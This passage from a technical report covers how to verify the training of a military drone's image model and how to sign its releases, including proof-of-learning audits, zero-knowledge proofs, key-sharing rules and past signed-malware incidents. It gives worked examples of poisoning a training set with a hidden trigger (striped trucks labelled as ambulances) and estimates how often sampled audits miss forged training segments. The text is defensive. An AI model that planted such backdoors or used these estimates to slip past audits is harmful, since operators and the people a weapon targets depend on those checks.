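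Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) took another approach, based on models' tendency to fit examples unusually well for a while after training on them. If a checkpoint doesn't show this for the batches in the log, the log is suspect. Srivastava and colleagues say the method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but warn that the tendency may not always hold. More important for sabotage, Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) found that the method does not reliably detect undeclared data, since a model can fit all the declared examples and still have learned from others.

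Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance, because a re-run segment either matches or it doesn't. But the auditor still has to re-run a forged segment to detect the forgery. Suppose the drone model's training has 1,000 segments and the auditor re-runs 100 chosen at random. If the developer forged one segment, the auditor has only a 10 percent chance of catching it. If the developer forged ten, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 percent, so the auditor catches the forgery about 65 percent of the time.

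| Segments re-run, out of 1,000 | Chance of catching ten forged segments | Chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 10% |
| 260 | 95% | 26% |
| 950 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Donaghy and colleagues point out that a developer can plant a backdoor with only a few examples, so random checks are unlikely to catch one. Random checks are much more likely to catch a developer who skipped a large part of the training to save money.

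The odds also depend on two precautions. First, the developer must commit to the whole log, by handing over its hash, before learning which segments the auditor will draw. Second, the auditor must check that the hash at the end of each segment matches the hash at the start of the next, and that the last one matches the hash of the finished model. Nguyen and colleagues admit that under their protocol as described, which lacks this check, a developer could log one run and submit the model from another.

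Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on very small models, of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The auditor re-ran ten segments of 50 steps each. When a developer had faked a tenth of the run, 31 to 47 percent of the fakes passed, depending on the type of model, but none passed when half the run was faked. The full system wrongly rejected no genuine runs for two of the model types and 4.4 percent for the third. Tampering confined to one segment would have gone undetected at least 88 percent of the time. The researchers also tried to detect fakes from statistics about the training, without re-running anything, but did little better than chance when the faker had copied genuine statistics. They did not test logs forged specifically to pass a re-run.

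Liu and Sharma's software checks training as it happens by recording a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeating a random 1 percent of the updates. This added at most 19 percent to the training time and 11 percent to memory use for a model of 2.02 billion weights. It detected data poisoning almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found effective. A 1 percent check was enough only because the poisoned examples in the test were spread over many updates. The chance of missing all the affected updates is under 1 percent if there are 500 of them, but 99 percent if there is only one. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot alter or imitate a scrambled program running on the developer's own machine. A defence ministry should be slow to accept that assumption about a supplier it has reason to distrust.

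### Proving the training without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. To prove a training run, the developer commits to the data and the starting weights, then turns every multiplication, addition and adjustment into equations. The proof shows that the equations hold. The auditor can check it quickly, without seeing the data or repeating the training. Because the proof covers every step instead of a sample, a single forged step would make it fail.

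*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is far harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because it is long, often random, and each step depends on the last. Early work by Garg and colleagues in 2023 handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In 2024, a system named Kaizen worked on an image network with 10 million weights, but took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, according to Srivastava and colleagues. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per step, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's would take 2.3 years, and OPEN-1B has about 160 times as many weights as that image network. Liu and Sharma report that a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues needs less than a second per update at 10 million weights, but they still consider such methods too slow for practical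 use.

Liang and colleagues get much better times by proving a model's test score instead. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks test data, and the developer proves the model's score on that data. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Checking took under half a second. This could help a buyer who wants test results for a model that the seller won't hand over, but it doesn't show how the weights were produced. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, and like any compressed model, that copy may behave differently from the original.

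The most realistic near-term target for tracing lineage is probably a small adapter. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapter training the natural place to start because it changes so few of the weights.

### Secret data, old chips and bought models

Proof-of-learning can expose most of a classified dataset to the auditor, even though Jia and colleagues let the developer publish hashes of the examples and reveal only those in the segments the auditor draws. Suppose the 1,000 segments cover 25 epochs, and the auditor re-runs a tenth of each epoch. Every image appears once in each epoch, so it has 25 chances of being drawn, and by Jia and colleagues' formula the auditor will see about 93 percent of the images. The audit therefore has to go to a second team cleared to see the dataset, preferably one that doesn't answer to the programme that trained the model. Zero-knowledge proofs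 would avoid this problem if they were fast enough. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a design, ZkAudit, in which an auditor could also query the hidden dataset.

Weapons often stay in service long after the chips that trained their software have gone out of production, and a later chip from the same company may not give the same results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's last few generations round differently inside their matrix units, and that NVIDIA has not officially documented this. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a method intended to reproduce a particular GPU's arithmetic exactly on ordinary processors, which could allow inspectors to check old training records without the original chips. It would be safer to train with a method that works across chips from the start, or to store a few of the original machines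 with their software. Loosening the tolerance until the new chip passes would make it possible again to forge a record.

Commercial base models are harder to trace. Jia and colleagues require any model that starts from existing weights to come with a training record for those weights too, back to a random start. Few suppliers of leading models would hand over their training data, and few customers could afford to repeat the training run even with that data. Auditable alternatives exist but are weaker so far. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for a comparable open model trained on ten times as much text. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the overhead of reproducibility.

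An armed force can record the hash of the base model it received and repeat its own fine-tuning from there. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the effort of the original training, so a full re-run is often practical. If the result matches, the force knows that its own contractor added nothing undeclared. It still has only the supplier's signed statement about how the base model was trained, and a backdoor in that model may survive the fine-tuning.

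### Why a perfect re-run reproduces poisoned data

Even a complete and exact replay confirms only that the recorded data and steps produce the approved weights, not that the data was free of tampering. Suppose somebody secretly added 200 photographs to the drone model's dataset, each showing a military truck with a white stripe and labeled "ambulance". If the training record includes the hashes of those photographs, the second team will load the same poisoned files, take the same steps and get the same weights, including the tendency to mistake striped trucks for ambulances.

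The replay does rule out poison that isn't in the declared dataset. Donaghy and colleagues write that their audit likewise doesn't remove bias but identifies exactly which data could have caused it. People can then search the declared data for doctored examples, though this work is slow and uncertain.

Once someone finds the photographs, investigators can use the record to look up which other models trained on the same files. Liu and Sharma's system is designed for such queries and can also show that a given example was not used. The developer can then remove the 200 photographs and repeat the run with everything else unchanged, but the authority must test and approve the result as a new version.

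## Signing and releasing an approved version

Once an authority approves a version, each of the 400 drones must be able to verify that approval itself. A digital signature on the manifest makes this possible. Unlike a memo, it can also prevent anyone from loading a different file, as long as the drones are set to reject anything unsigned.

### From approval to installation

The authority's staff begin a release by comparing the manifest with the test record. They confirm that every hash in the manifest belongs to a file the testers had, and that the manifest marks the compiled model, not its source, as the one the drone may run.

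The keyholders then sign the manifest. Their private keys stay inside hardware security modules, locked-down devices that create a key, sign with it and never release it. This makes the keys very hard to copy, but anyone with permission to operate a module can still use it to sign any file.

The package then goes to the depots. The route needn't be secure, because the drone's check fails if a file changes on the way. CoSAI makes the same point about the public sites that distribute civilian models. Signing doesn't conceal the weights, so a programme that wants to keep them secret also has to encrypt them.

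The drone first checks the signatures, using public keys it already holds. It then confirms that the manifest is for its type of drone, hashes each file and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If the drone writes the new files to a spare area of memory, it can keep running the old version until the new one passes. CoSAI also recommends a check immediately before the model loads, since a file can change in storage.

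An intruder who can replace the drone's public keys can sign with their own private keys and pass every check. NVIDIA has signed every model in its catalogue since March 2025, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how users download the certificate containing NVIDIA's public key from the same catalogue service. Somebody who controlled that service could in principle replace the model, signature and certificate together. A weapon needs stricter protection than this civilian practice provides, so a drone should get its public keys separately from its models, such as at the factory.

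### What the signature asserts

A valid signature shows that the manifest was signed with a particular private key, but not that the keyholder read the manifest, that anyone tested the files, or that the approval is still in effect.

CoSAI sorts signed claims about models into those about integrity, those about provenance and those about other properties, such as a test score. These categories roughly match identity, lineage and fitness. How far any claim can be trusted depends on who signed it. If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI recommends trusting that signer less in future. That may work between companies, but a drone may already have attacked the wrong vehicle by then.

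Each signing key should also have only one meaning. Suppose engineers sign an experimental version to try on one test drone. If they use the key for approved releases, all 400 drones will accept it. Engineers can avoid this by signing experimental versions with a separate key that only test drones accept. For the same reason, developers should not use the release key to sign a version just to show that they made it.

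### Tools for signing and distributing updates

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of OpenSSF's signing library in April 2025. The library works with models of any size and file type. It stores the list of hashes and the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

By default, the library uses Sigstore, a free online signing service. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the signing computer proves its identity online and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. This means there is no long-lived private key to steal. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a log, where a company can look for signatures it never authorised.

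Signing through Sigstore's public service suits a software company better than a weapons programme. The signing computer has to reach the certificate service and the log, and an adversary could learn from the public log when a new version is coming. Checking a signature is easier, because the certificate and the proof of the log entry can travel with the model, and a drone that already holds Sigstore's public keys could check them without a connection. The signing library also accepts ordinary key pairs, and Maruseac and colleagues list private Sigstore installations as another option. For a weapon, an ordinary key pair in a hardware module is probably the simplest option.

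The library cannot replace a lost key or decide which drone should get which version. The Update Framework (TUF), an open-source design for distributing civilian software, handles more of this by dividing the signing among four roles. The root role lists the valid keys for every role and how many signatures each needs. The targets role signs the hashes of the files. The snapshot role signs a list of which versions of these records belong together, and the timestamp role signs a short-lived statement that the list is current. The root keys can stay in a safe, while the timestamp key is usually kept on a connected server because it signs so often.

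Uptane adapts this design to cars, which contain many small computers. One repository holds records of all the approved software, signed with offline keys. A second, called the director, uses online keys to sign instructions for which of those versions each car should install. Computers that check both repositories install a file only if the two records of it match, so an intruder who takes over the director can't make them install unapproved software. Uptane also allows weaker computers to check only the director's signature, but a weapon's designers should not allow this for the board that runs the model.

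SUIT, a software update standard from the internet standards body IETF, is for devices too small to run more complex update systems. A SUIT manifest gives the type of device, the hash and size of the update file, and a short series of commands to check, install and start the update. The manifest and the file can arrive together on a memory stick.

| Tool | Online services needed to sign | Online services the weapon needs |
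|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF library with Sigstore | Certificate service and log | None, if the proof travels with the model |
| OpenSSF library with ordinary keys | None | None |
| TUF | Usually a server for the timestamp key | Regular contact, or a local copy of fresh records |
| Uptane | The director's server | Contact with the director and a trusted source of time |
| SUIT | None | None |

All of these come from civilian computing, and none was designed for a drone that may spend months in a crate. A programme could use SUIT or the OpenSSF format for the package and divide the keys among roles as TUF does. A depot computer could act as the director and send fresh records to each drone by cable.

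### Who holds the keys

Anyone who can produce a valid set of signatures can change the weapon, whatever the regulations require. Armed forces publish very little about who has this ability.

A contractor that holds the only signing key can fix faults quickly, since its engineers know the software. It can also change the weapon without asking the government, or refuse to change it, and if it goes out of business, the fleet may be stuck with the last version it signed. Only a contract then enforces the White House's rule against material changes without the government's approval.

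The programme office, which buys and manages the weapon, represents the government but has a schedule to meet and often relies on the contractor to explain the software. The service that flies the drones knows best what its units need, but it also has the strongest reason to release a retrained model before anyone has approved it. A civilian authority faces less of that pressure, but its officials take longer to reach in an emergency and are less able to judge a technical change.

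Splitting the signing keys among several bodies lets them check one another, but how well this works depends on which signatures the drone requires. Suppose the contractor, programme office, service, test organisation and civilian authority hold one key each, and the drone accepts any three signatures. The contractor, programme office and service can then release a version that the test organisation and the civilian authority have never seen. If the law gives the decision to the civilian authority, the drone has to require that authority's signature and two others.

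The root keys matter even more because their holders can replace all the other keys. A contractor that controls the root keys can appoint itself to every role, so the approving authority should control them and preferably require several people to use them.

A key can also be restricted to signing certain files. TUF lets the holder of the targets role delegate the signing of those files to someone else. A field commander could have a key that can sign the mission boundary but not the model, while the drone still enforces the outer limits in the approved configuration. This would give units some of the speed they want without letting them change the model or those limits.

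### Three signatures out of five

Suppose an enemy has an independent 5 percent chance of obtaining each of five keys over some period. Under a three-of-five rule, the enemy needs at least three. There are ten ways to choose three keys, so the chance of losing exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113 percent. Adding the chances of losing four or five brings the total to about 0.12 percent.

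A stricter rule makes stolen keys less useful, but absent keyholders are more likely to delay an urgent fix. The last column of the table assumes that each keyholder independently has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when the fix is ready.

| Signatures the drone requires | Chance that an enemy can sign | Chance that absences block a release |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder | 5% | 10% |
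| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| The civilian authority and any two of the other four | 0.07% | 10% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring the civilian authority's signature reduces the risk from key theft a little further, but the authority's absence would then be enough to block a release. Giving a deputy a second key would help, but it would add another key to guard.

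These figures depend on the keys failing independently. If all five are stored in the same model of hardware module, one design flaw could expose them together. A 1 percent chance of such a flaw raises the combined risk from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. A programme can reduce this risk by buying modules from different makers and keeping them at different sites. It should also have the drone count the signatures itself. Otherwise, a single module may hold one key and require three passwords, and an attacker would need to compromise only that module.

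The five signers' checks are not independent if all five receive the same poisoned file. If someone has corrupted the computer that builds the release, every signer sees the same manifest and hashes, and every signature is genuine. If there is a 2 percent chance that the build computer is corrupt, the chance that the fleet gets a poisoned release is also 2 percent, whether one person signs or five do. The next section describes cases in which malicious updates had valid signatures.

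Signers can help only if they examine the release and use different evidence. One might repeat the final tests on their own drone, while another has a separate team compile the model on a separate machine. Even then, a three-of-five rule allows a release to go ahead over two objections. Suppose each signer has an independent 30 percent chance of spotting the poison and refusing to sign. With one signer, the poisoned release gets through 70 percent of the time. With five signers, of whom any three are enough, it gets through 84 percent of the time. If any of the five can stop the release by reporting a fault, that falls to 17 percent. The authority therefore needs a rule that any refusal on technical grounds halts the release until somebody explains it, and that a release can go ahead with fewer than five signatures only if the missing signers are absent.

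### Weapons that outlive their cryptography

An enemy who can work out private keys from public ones doesn't need to steal the private keys. Every drone carries the public keys, so capturing one drone would be enough to get them. A three-of-five rule would not stop the enemy if all five keys used the same broken mathematics.

Most digital signatures today use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both by doing certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer, but nobody has publicly shown one of that size. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) rules out larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys as a solution and lists the replacements for US national security systems, a legal category that includes equipment built into weapons.

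The CNSA 2.0 suite approves ML-DSA signatures for any purpose, and LMS and XMSS signatures for software and firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs a device). ML-DSA's security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The security of LMS and XMSS depends only on hash functions.

An LMS key is a hash tree built over a fixed number of one-time keys, and its root is the public key. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and using the same one twice can let an enemy forge signatures. A tree with 1,024 one-time keys would cover monthly releases for 85 years at one signature each. If the programme also signed a separate calibration file for each of the 400 drones every month, the keys would run out in the third month. Larger trees exist, including one with about a million keys, and the NSA suggests ML-DSA where a programme needs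 more signatures than one LMS or XMSS key can reasonably provide.

Restoring an old backup of an LMS key is a particular hazard because it could bring back one-time keys that the signer has already used. The NSA advises signing and tracking which keys have been used in hardware, and insists that backup procedures prevent reuse. Entrust, which sells such hardware, points out in *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) that customers normally run modules in pairs and back up their keys, so the rule disrupts ordinary practice.

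CNSA 2.0 also requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 for general hashing, instead of the SHA-256 that many civilian tools use. With SHA-384, the two hashes per drone in the example fleet would grow from 25.6 to 38.4 kilobytes in total, a negligible increase. ML-DSA signatures are also larger, at 4,627 bytes each in the version the NSA requires. Three would take about 14 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a 500 MB model but could strain a very small device.

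The deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography are close. Entrust quotes the NSA's dates for signing software and firmware. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the date for new purchases, and Stern (2026), of the NSA, sets out the later milestones.

| Date | Requirement for US national security systems |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Prefer CNSA 2.0 for signing software and firmware, where available |
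| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 2030 | Use only CNSA 2.0 for signing software and firmware; all equipment should be capable of quantum resistance |
| 2031 | All national security systems should be quantum-resistant |

The NSA prioritized firmware signing because designers often fix a device's signature-checking method for the life of the device. Fielded systems must also change unless they receive a waiver.

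### The weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up the change, citing discoveries by AI companies affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (NSA, 2026). Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which include ML-DSA.

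Neither document names an affected scheme, and the companies are withholding their methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. His advice is not official confirmation, but a weapons programme can act on it anyway because CNSA 2.0 already requires it to replace both RSA and elliptic curves.

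A few days earlier, Anthropic had also published separate research on lattices, which does concern the mathematics behind ML-DSA. It describes a quantum method that would beat earlier attacks if one parameter of the lattice grew extremely large, but ML-DSA fixes that parameter at 256. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) estimated that even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve but can't yet tell whether any improvement will threaten the standards. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) recommends that current users change nothing for now, because a rushed replacement is the greater risk.

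Attacks can weaken newer signature schemes too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used.

CIRG recommends combining signature schemes with different mathematical foundations. A drone could require one LMS signature and one ML-DSA signature, so that a forger would have to break both a hash-based scheme and a lattice-based one. If the drone accepts signatures from any three of five keyholders, it still has to require at least one of each type, because at least three of the five keys will be of the same type and a forger who broke that type could produce all three signatures.

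### Changing the keys in a fielded drone

The safest time to change a signature scheme is before an enemy can forge the old signatures, because after that a drone can't distinguish the authority's update from the enemy's. The authority signs an update with the old keys, and the update installs the new public keys and the program that checks the new signatures. Once a drone has accepted a release signed with the new keys, it stops accepting the old ones.

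This works only if an update can change the part of the drone that checks signatures. If the manufacturer fixed an elliptic-curve key into the start-up chip, an update can replace the later checks, but the first one stays as weak as before. The NSA warns that such equipment may need new hardware. A depot that can refit 40 drones a week would need ten weeks for the example fleet, plus time to buy and test the new boards. Buyers can avoid much of this work by asking for quantum-resistant start-up checks in the first contract, with enough spare memory and processing power for another change later.

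## When a valid signature covered a malicious update

Attackers have several times put malicious software on other people's machines under a manufacturer's genuine signature. Usually they obtained a signing key or inserted their code into a file that the manufacturer's system then signed, so they didn't need to break any cryptography. Nearly all the public cases come from civilian and industrial computing.

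### Stolen keys

The makers of Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, signed its drivers with the private keys of two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows accepted them. The earliest signed driver dates from January 2010. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found the worm that June. The certificate issuer revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, and the next day researchers found a Stuxnet driver signed with JMicron's key. By late September, the antivirus company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers.

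Windows trusted any hardware company with a valid certificate, so the attackers could steal from whichever was easiest. A drone can be restricted to the keys of its own programme's signers, so that a key stolen from anyone else would not work on it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, describes how a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own login tokens, the messages a mail server uses to identify who has logged in. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts, in some cases for at least six weeks. Microsoft had made the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, stopped doing so in 2021 after an outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw let the key open business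 and government accounts as well.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first, through an alert it had written for a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work in March 2024, the company still did not know how the group had got the key. The only sign that a key has been stolen may be signatures its owner can't account for.

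Between June and November 2018, ASUS's own servers distributed a malicious version of the program that updates its computers. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) suggests that the attackers signed it with stolen or misused keys, although people often describe it as a poisoned build that ASUS signed. The attackers had altered a program that ASUS compiled in 2015. They signed it with two certificates, while genuine updaters carried a different one that required special hardware. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had probably copied the two certificates or taken over an ASUS machine that held them.

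More than 57,000 of Kaspersky's customers installed the malicious updater. Kaspersky thought the total might exceed a million, while CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives about 500,000. ASUS disputed Kaspersky's figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Asus Challenges Kaspersky's Operation ShadowHammer Numbers*. ASUS had also signed at least 3,000 legitimate files with the two certificates, which made the certificates hard to revoke. A month after Kaspersky reported the problem, ASUS was still signing new software with one of them.

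The updater looked for about 600 particular computers and stayed dormant on the rest, which helps explain why nobody caught it until January 2019. Trials on a few drones could miss a malicious update for the same reason. If the update acted on only 2 of the 400 drones, a trial on ten drones picked at random would have about a 5 percent chance of including at least one of them.

### A forged certificate

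Flame, an espionage program that researchers found on computers in the Middle East in May 2012, posed as a security update from Microsoft. Its makers did not need Microsoft's signing key because, as Microsoft (2012) acknowledged, the certificates it gave business customers for checking software licences could also sign programs in Microsoft's name.

On Windows Vista and later versions, the attackers also had to exploit MD5, an old hash method. People can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, and a signature on one is then valid for the other. Reavey (2012), in *Security Advisory 2718704*, adds that the attackers had to intercept the connection between a computer and Microsoft's update service. Marc Stevens, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, found that the forgery used a previously unknown form of the attack on MD5, which he said "required world-class cryptanalysis".

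By early estimates, Flame had infected about 1,000 computers, and it had probably been in use for at least two years. Microsoft invalidated every certificate from the licensing service, past and present, because that protected the most customers soonest. There is no known way to repeat Flame's hash collision attack against SHA-256 or SHA-384, but a drone that still accepts an older hash method for compatibility is only as safe as that method.

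### Poisoned builds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers got into the system that compiled Orion and made it swap in an altered source file containing a backdoor during the build. The company's stored source code stayed clean, so reviewers saw nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the finished updates as usual. It released them starting in March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. The attackers then broke into only a small fraction of those customers' networks. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a theft of its own tools.

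In December 2024 an attacker compromised software much closer to that of the example drones. The target was Ultralytics, which publishes the widely used YOLO image-recognition models and the programs that run them. The attacker contaminated stored files that the project's automated release process reused, and two releases went out with code that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. PyPI, the site that distributes Python software, reported in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) that both came through the project's normal release process. The developers issued clean versions, but the attacker then published two more malicious ones using an old upload credential that nobody had cancelled.

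*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious releases were available for more than 12 hours in total. Some users noticed because Google had banned them from its Colab computing service for suspected abuse. Nobody knows how many people installed the releases. One release sent reports from the machines it reached, and 100 reports from Linux machines arrived in 43 seconds. Of those, 44 came from GitHub Actions, a service that projects use to build their software. Schulz and colleagues found no altered model file. The malicious code was in the programs around the model, so a check of the weights alone would have missed it.

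On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). As in the Ultralytics attack, they had contaminated stored files that the release process later loaded. Their code then took the temporary credential that the process used to identify itself to Sigstore, and used it to sign the packages.

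Each package therefore carried a genuine build record, a signed statement of which project, process and machine had produced it. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) points out that the records were accurate, because the real release process had been running at the time. According to Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, these were the first malicious packages on npm, the main site for JavaScript software, to carry valid records of this kind.

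*Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026), TanStack's own account, reports that an outside researcher spotted the attack within 20 minutes. That was too slow to contain it, and the malicious code spread itself to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a break-in at one downstream company that affected its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

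### Test keys in finished products

Secure boot, a start-up process that refuses to run software without a valid signature, depends on a master key that the manufacturer installs. American Megatrends, which supplies start-up software to many computer makers, gave them sample keys for testing, with names such as "DO NOT TRUST". Many makers never replaced them. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) found such keys in almost 900 device models, in firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024.

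Somebody had also posted the private half of one key online, in a file protected by a four-character password. Anyone with that key and access to an affected device could make it accept malicious start-up software. Binarly demonstrated this but reported no actual attacks. In *PKfail Two Months Later*, Pagani (2024) found test keys in 791 of 10,095 firmware files that people had uploaded for checking, or about 8 percent. The affected equipment included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

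Owners can replace these keys with a firmware update or with a tool that CERT/CC, a US centre for software vulnerabilities, recommends. Leaked keys for Intel's Boot Guard are a more lasting problem, because manufacturers fuse the key's hash into the hardware and nobody can change it afterwards (Binarly, 2025). A drone factory could cheaply avoid the problem by trying to load a file signed with the test key on each drone and refusing to ship any that accepts it.

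### The cases compared

| Case | What failed | Was the signature valid? | Unnoticed for | Reach | Found by | Step that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Two hardware companies' keys | Yes | About 5 months for the signed drivers | About 100,000 computers | VirusBlokAda | Accepting only keys meant for that equipment |
| Flame, 2012 | Licensing certificates and MD5 | Forged, but Windows accepted it | At least 2 years | About 1,000 computers | Several research groups | Restricting the certificates to licensing |
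| ASUS, 2018 | Two certificates, or a machine holding them | Yes | About 7 months | 57,000 computers confirmed, perhaps over a million | Kaspersky | Accepting updates only under the key held in hardware |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build system | Yes | About 9 months | Up to 18,000 customers | FireEye | Rebuilding on a separate system before signing |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A key for login tokens | Yes, but for the wrong type of account | At least a month | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | US State Department | Retiring the key on schedule |
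| PKfail, 2024 | Test keys that makers never replaced | It would be; no known attack | 12 years | Almost 900 device models | Binarly | Testing for sample keys before shipping |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Release process, then an old credential | Valid build records on the first two releases, none on the last two | Hours | Unknown | Users | Isolating release builds and cancelling the old credential |
| TanStack, 2026 | Release process | Yes | 20 minutes | 84 versions of 42 packages, then over 170 packages | Outside researcher | Isolating release builds |

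### A breach that reached drone firmware

No comparable case involving a weapon appears to be public. The closest is a July 2025 breach of the system that distributes "1001", firmware that Russian volunteers wrote to make civilian DJI drones more useful in combat. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that unidentified hackers got into the developers' servers, displayed false messages on the laptops that install the firmware, and shut the system down.

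The developers told hundreds of service centres to stop using the laptops. They later checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes, according to Shakirov in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*. This is the developers' own account, and they had reason to reassure their users. The check would also prove little if they compared the firmware with a hash stored on the breached servers. Neither The Record nor Shakirov reports whether the laptops check a signature.

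The developers claimed to have converted 250,000 drones by the end of May 2025, a figure nobody has verified. Shakirov calculates from their claims that they converted 500 to 560 drones a day. A malicious version that went unnoticed for a week could therefore have reached 3,500 to 3,900 drones, and owners can't remove "1001" after installing it. The hackers also did harm that signing can't prevent, without altering any firmware, because the service centres could not convert drones while the system was down.

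### Rebuilding the software independently

The best defence against an attack like the one on SolarWinds is for a second team to compile the same source code on its own machines and compare hashes before anyone signs the update. If the hashes match, neither build system altered the file, unless an attacker corrupted both in the same way.

Suppose each of two build systems has an independent 2 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that both are corrupt is 0.04 percent. But if both teams download the same outside library, and there is a 0.5 percent chance that somebody has poisoned it, the combined risk is about 0.54 percent. Most of that risk comes from what the two builds share, so the second team should get its compilers and libraries from a different source where it can.

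Compiling ordinary software twice often produces different files, even on uncompromised machines, because compilers insert the date, the name of a folder or a list of files in whatever order the disk returns them. Engineers have to find and remove each of these differences, and the second team needs the source code, which a supplier may refuse to hand over. Rebuilding also can't detect malicious code in the source itself, since both teams would compile it.

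### Build records and isolation

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a civilian standard for build records. Its first level only requires the developer to provide a record of how the software was built. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record. The third requires isolation, so one build can't plant files for another to use, reach the signing key or influence the machine that runs the next build.

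The TanStack attackers did all three. Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, described the malicious packages as having valid Level 3 records. The SLSA project disagrees. It rates npm's built-in records at Level 2 and argues that a true Level 3 service would have blocked the attack. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the standard does forbid sharing stored files in this way, so the project's reading seems right.

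A weapons programme therefore has to inspect the build service itself as well as its records. The malicious TanStack packages did come from the expected service, so checking their origin would not have helped. Both release runs failed because a test step had detected a problem, yet 84 versions still appeared on the public site. SLSA estimates that a simple alert for releases from failed runs would have caught this within minutes.

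Isolation doesn't show that the source code was safe to build. For that, SLSA has separate records of who wrote each change and whether somebody else reviewed it. Checking all these records on every drone would be impractical, but SLSA also lets a trusted checker examine them once and sign a short summary. A depot could do the full check, leaving each drone to verify one more signature.

### Transparency logs

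A transparency log is a list of signed releases. Its operator can add entries but can't secretly remove any. The operator keeps the entries in a hash tree and publishes the root, so readers who saved an earlier root can detect a changed entry. Proving that a release is among a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

Logs make it harder to use stolen keys in secret. Suppose the authority has approved 12 releases, and the drones accept only files that come with proof of a log entry. A thief who signs a thirteenth release must also enter it in the log, where the authority's staff can see that they never approved it. In the 2023 theft, the mail servers accepted forged tokens that Microsoft's identity system had never issued.

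A log also speeds up investigations. At Ultralytics, Sigstore's log and the build records showed that the first two bad releases had come through the project's own process, which narrowed the search to its source code and build. The last two had no such records, which suggested that they had been published outside that process. PyPI expects that kind of attack to become less effective once installation tools check for the records automatically.

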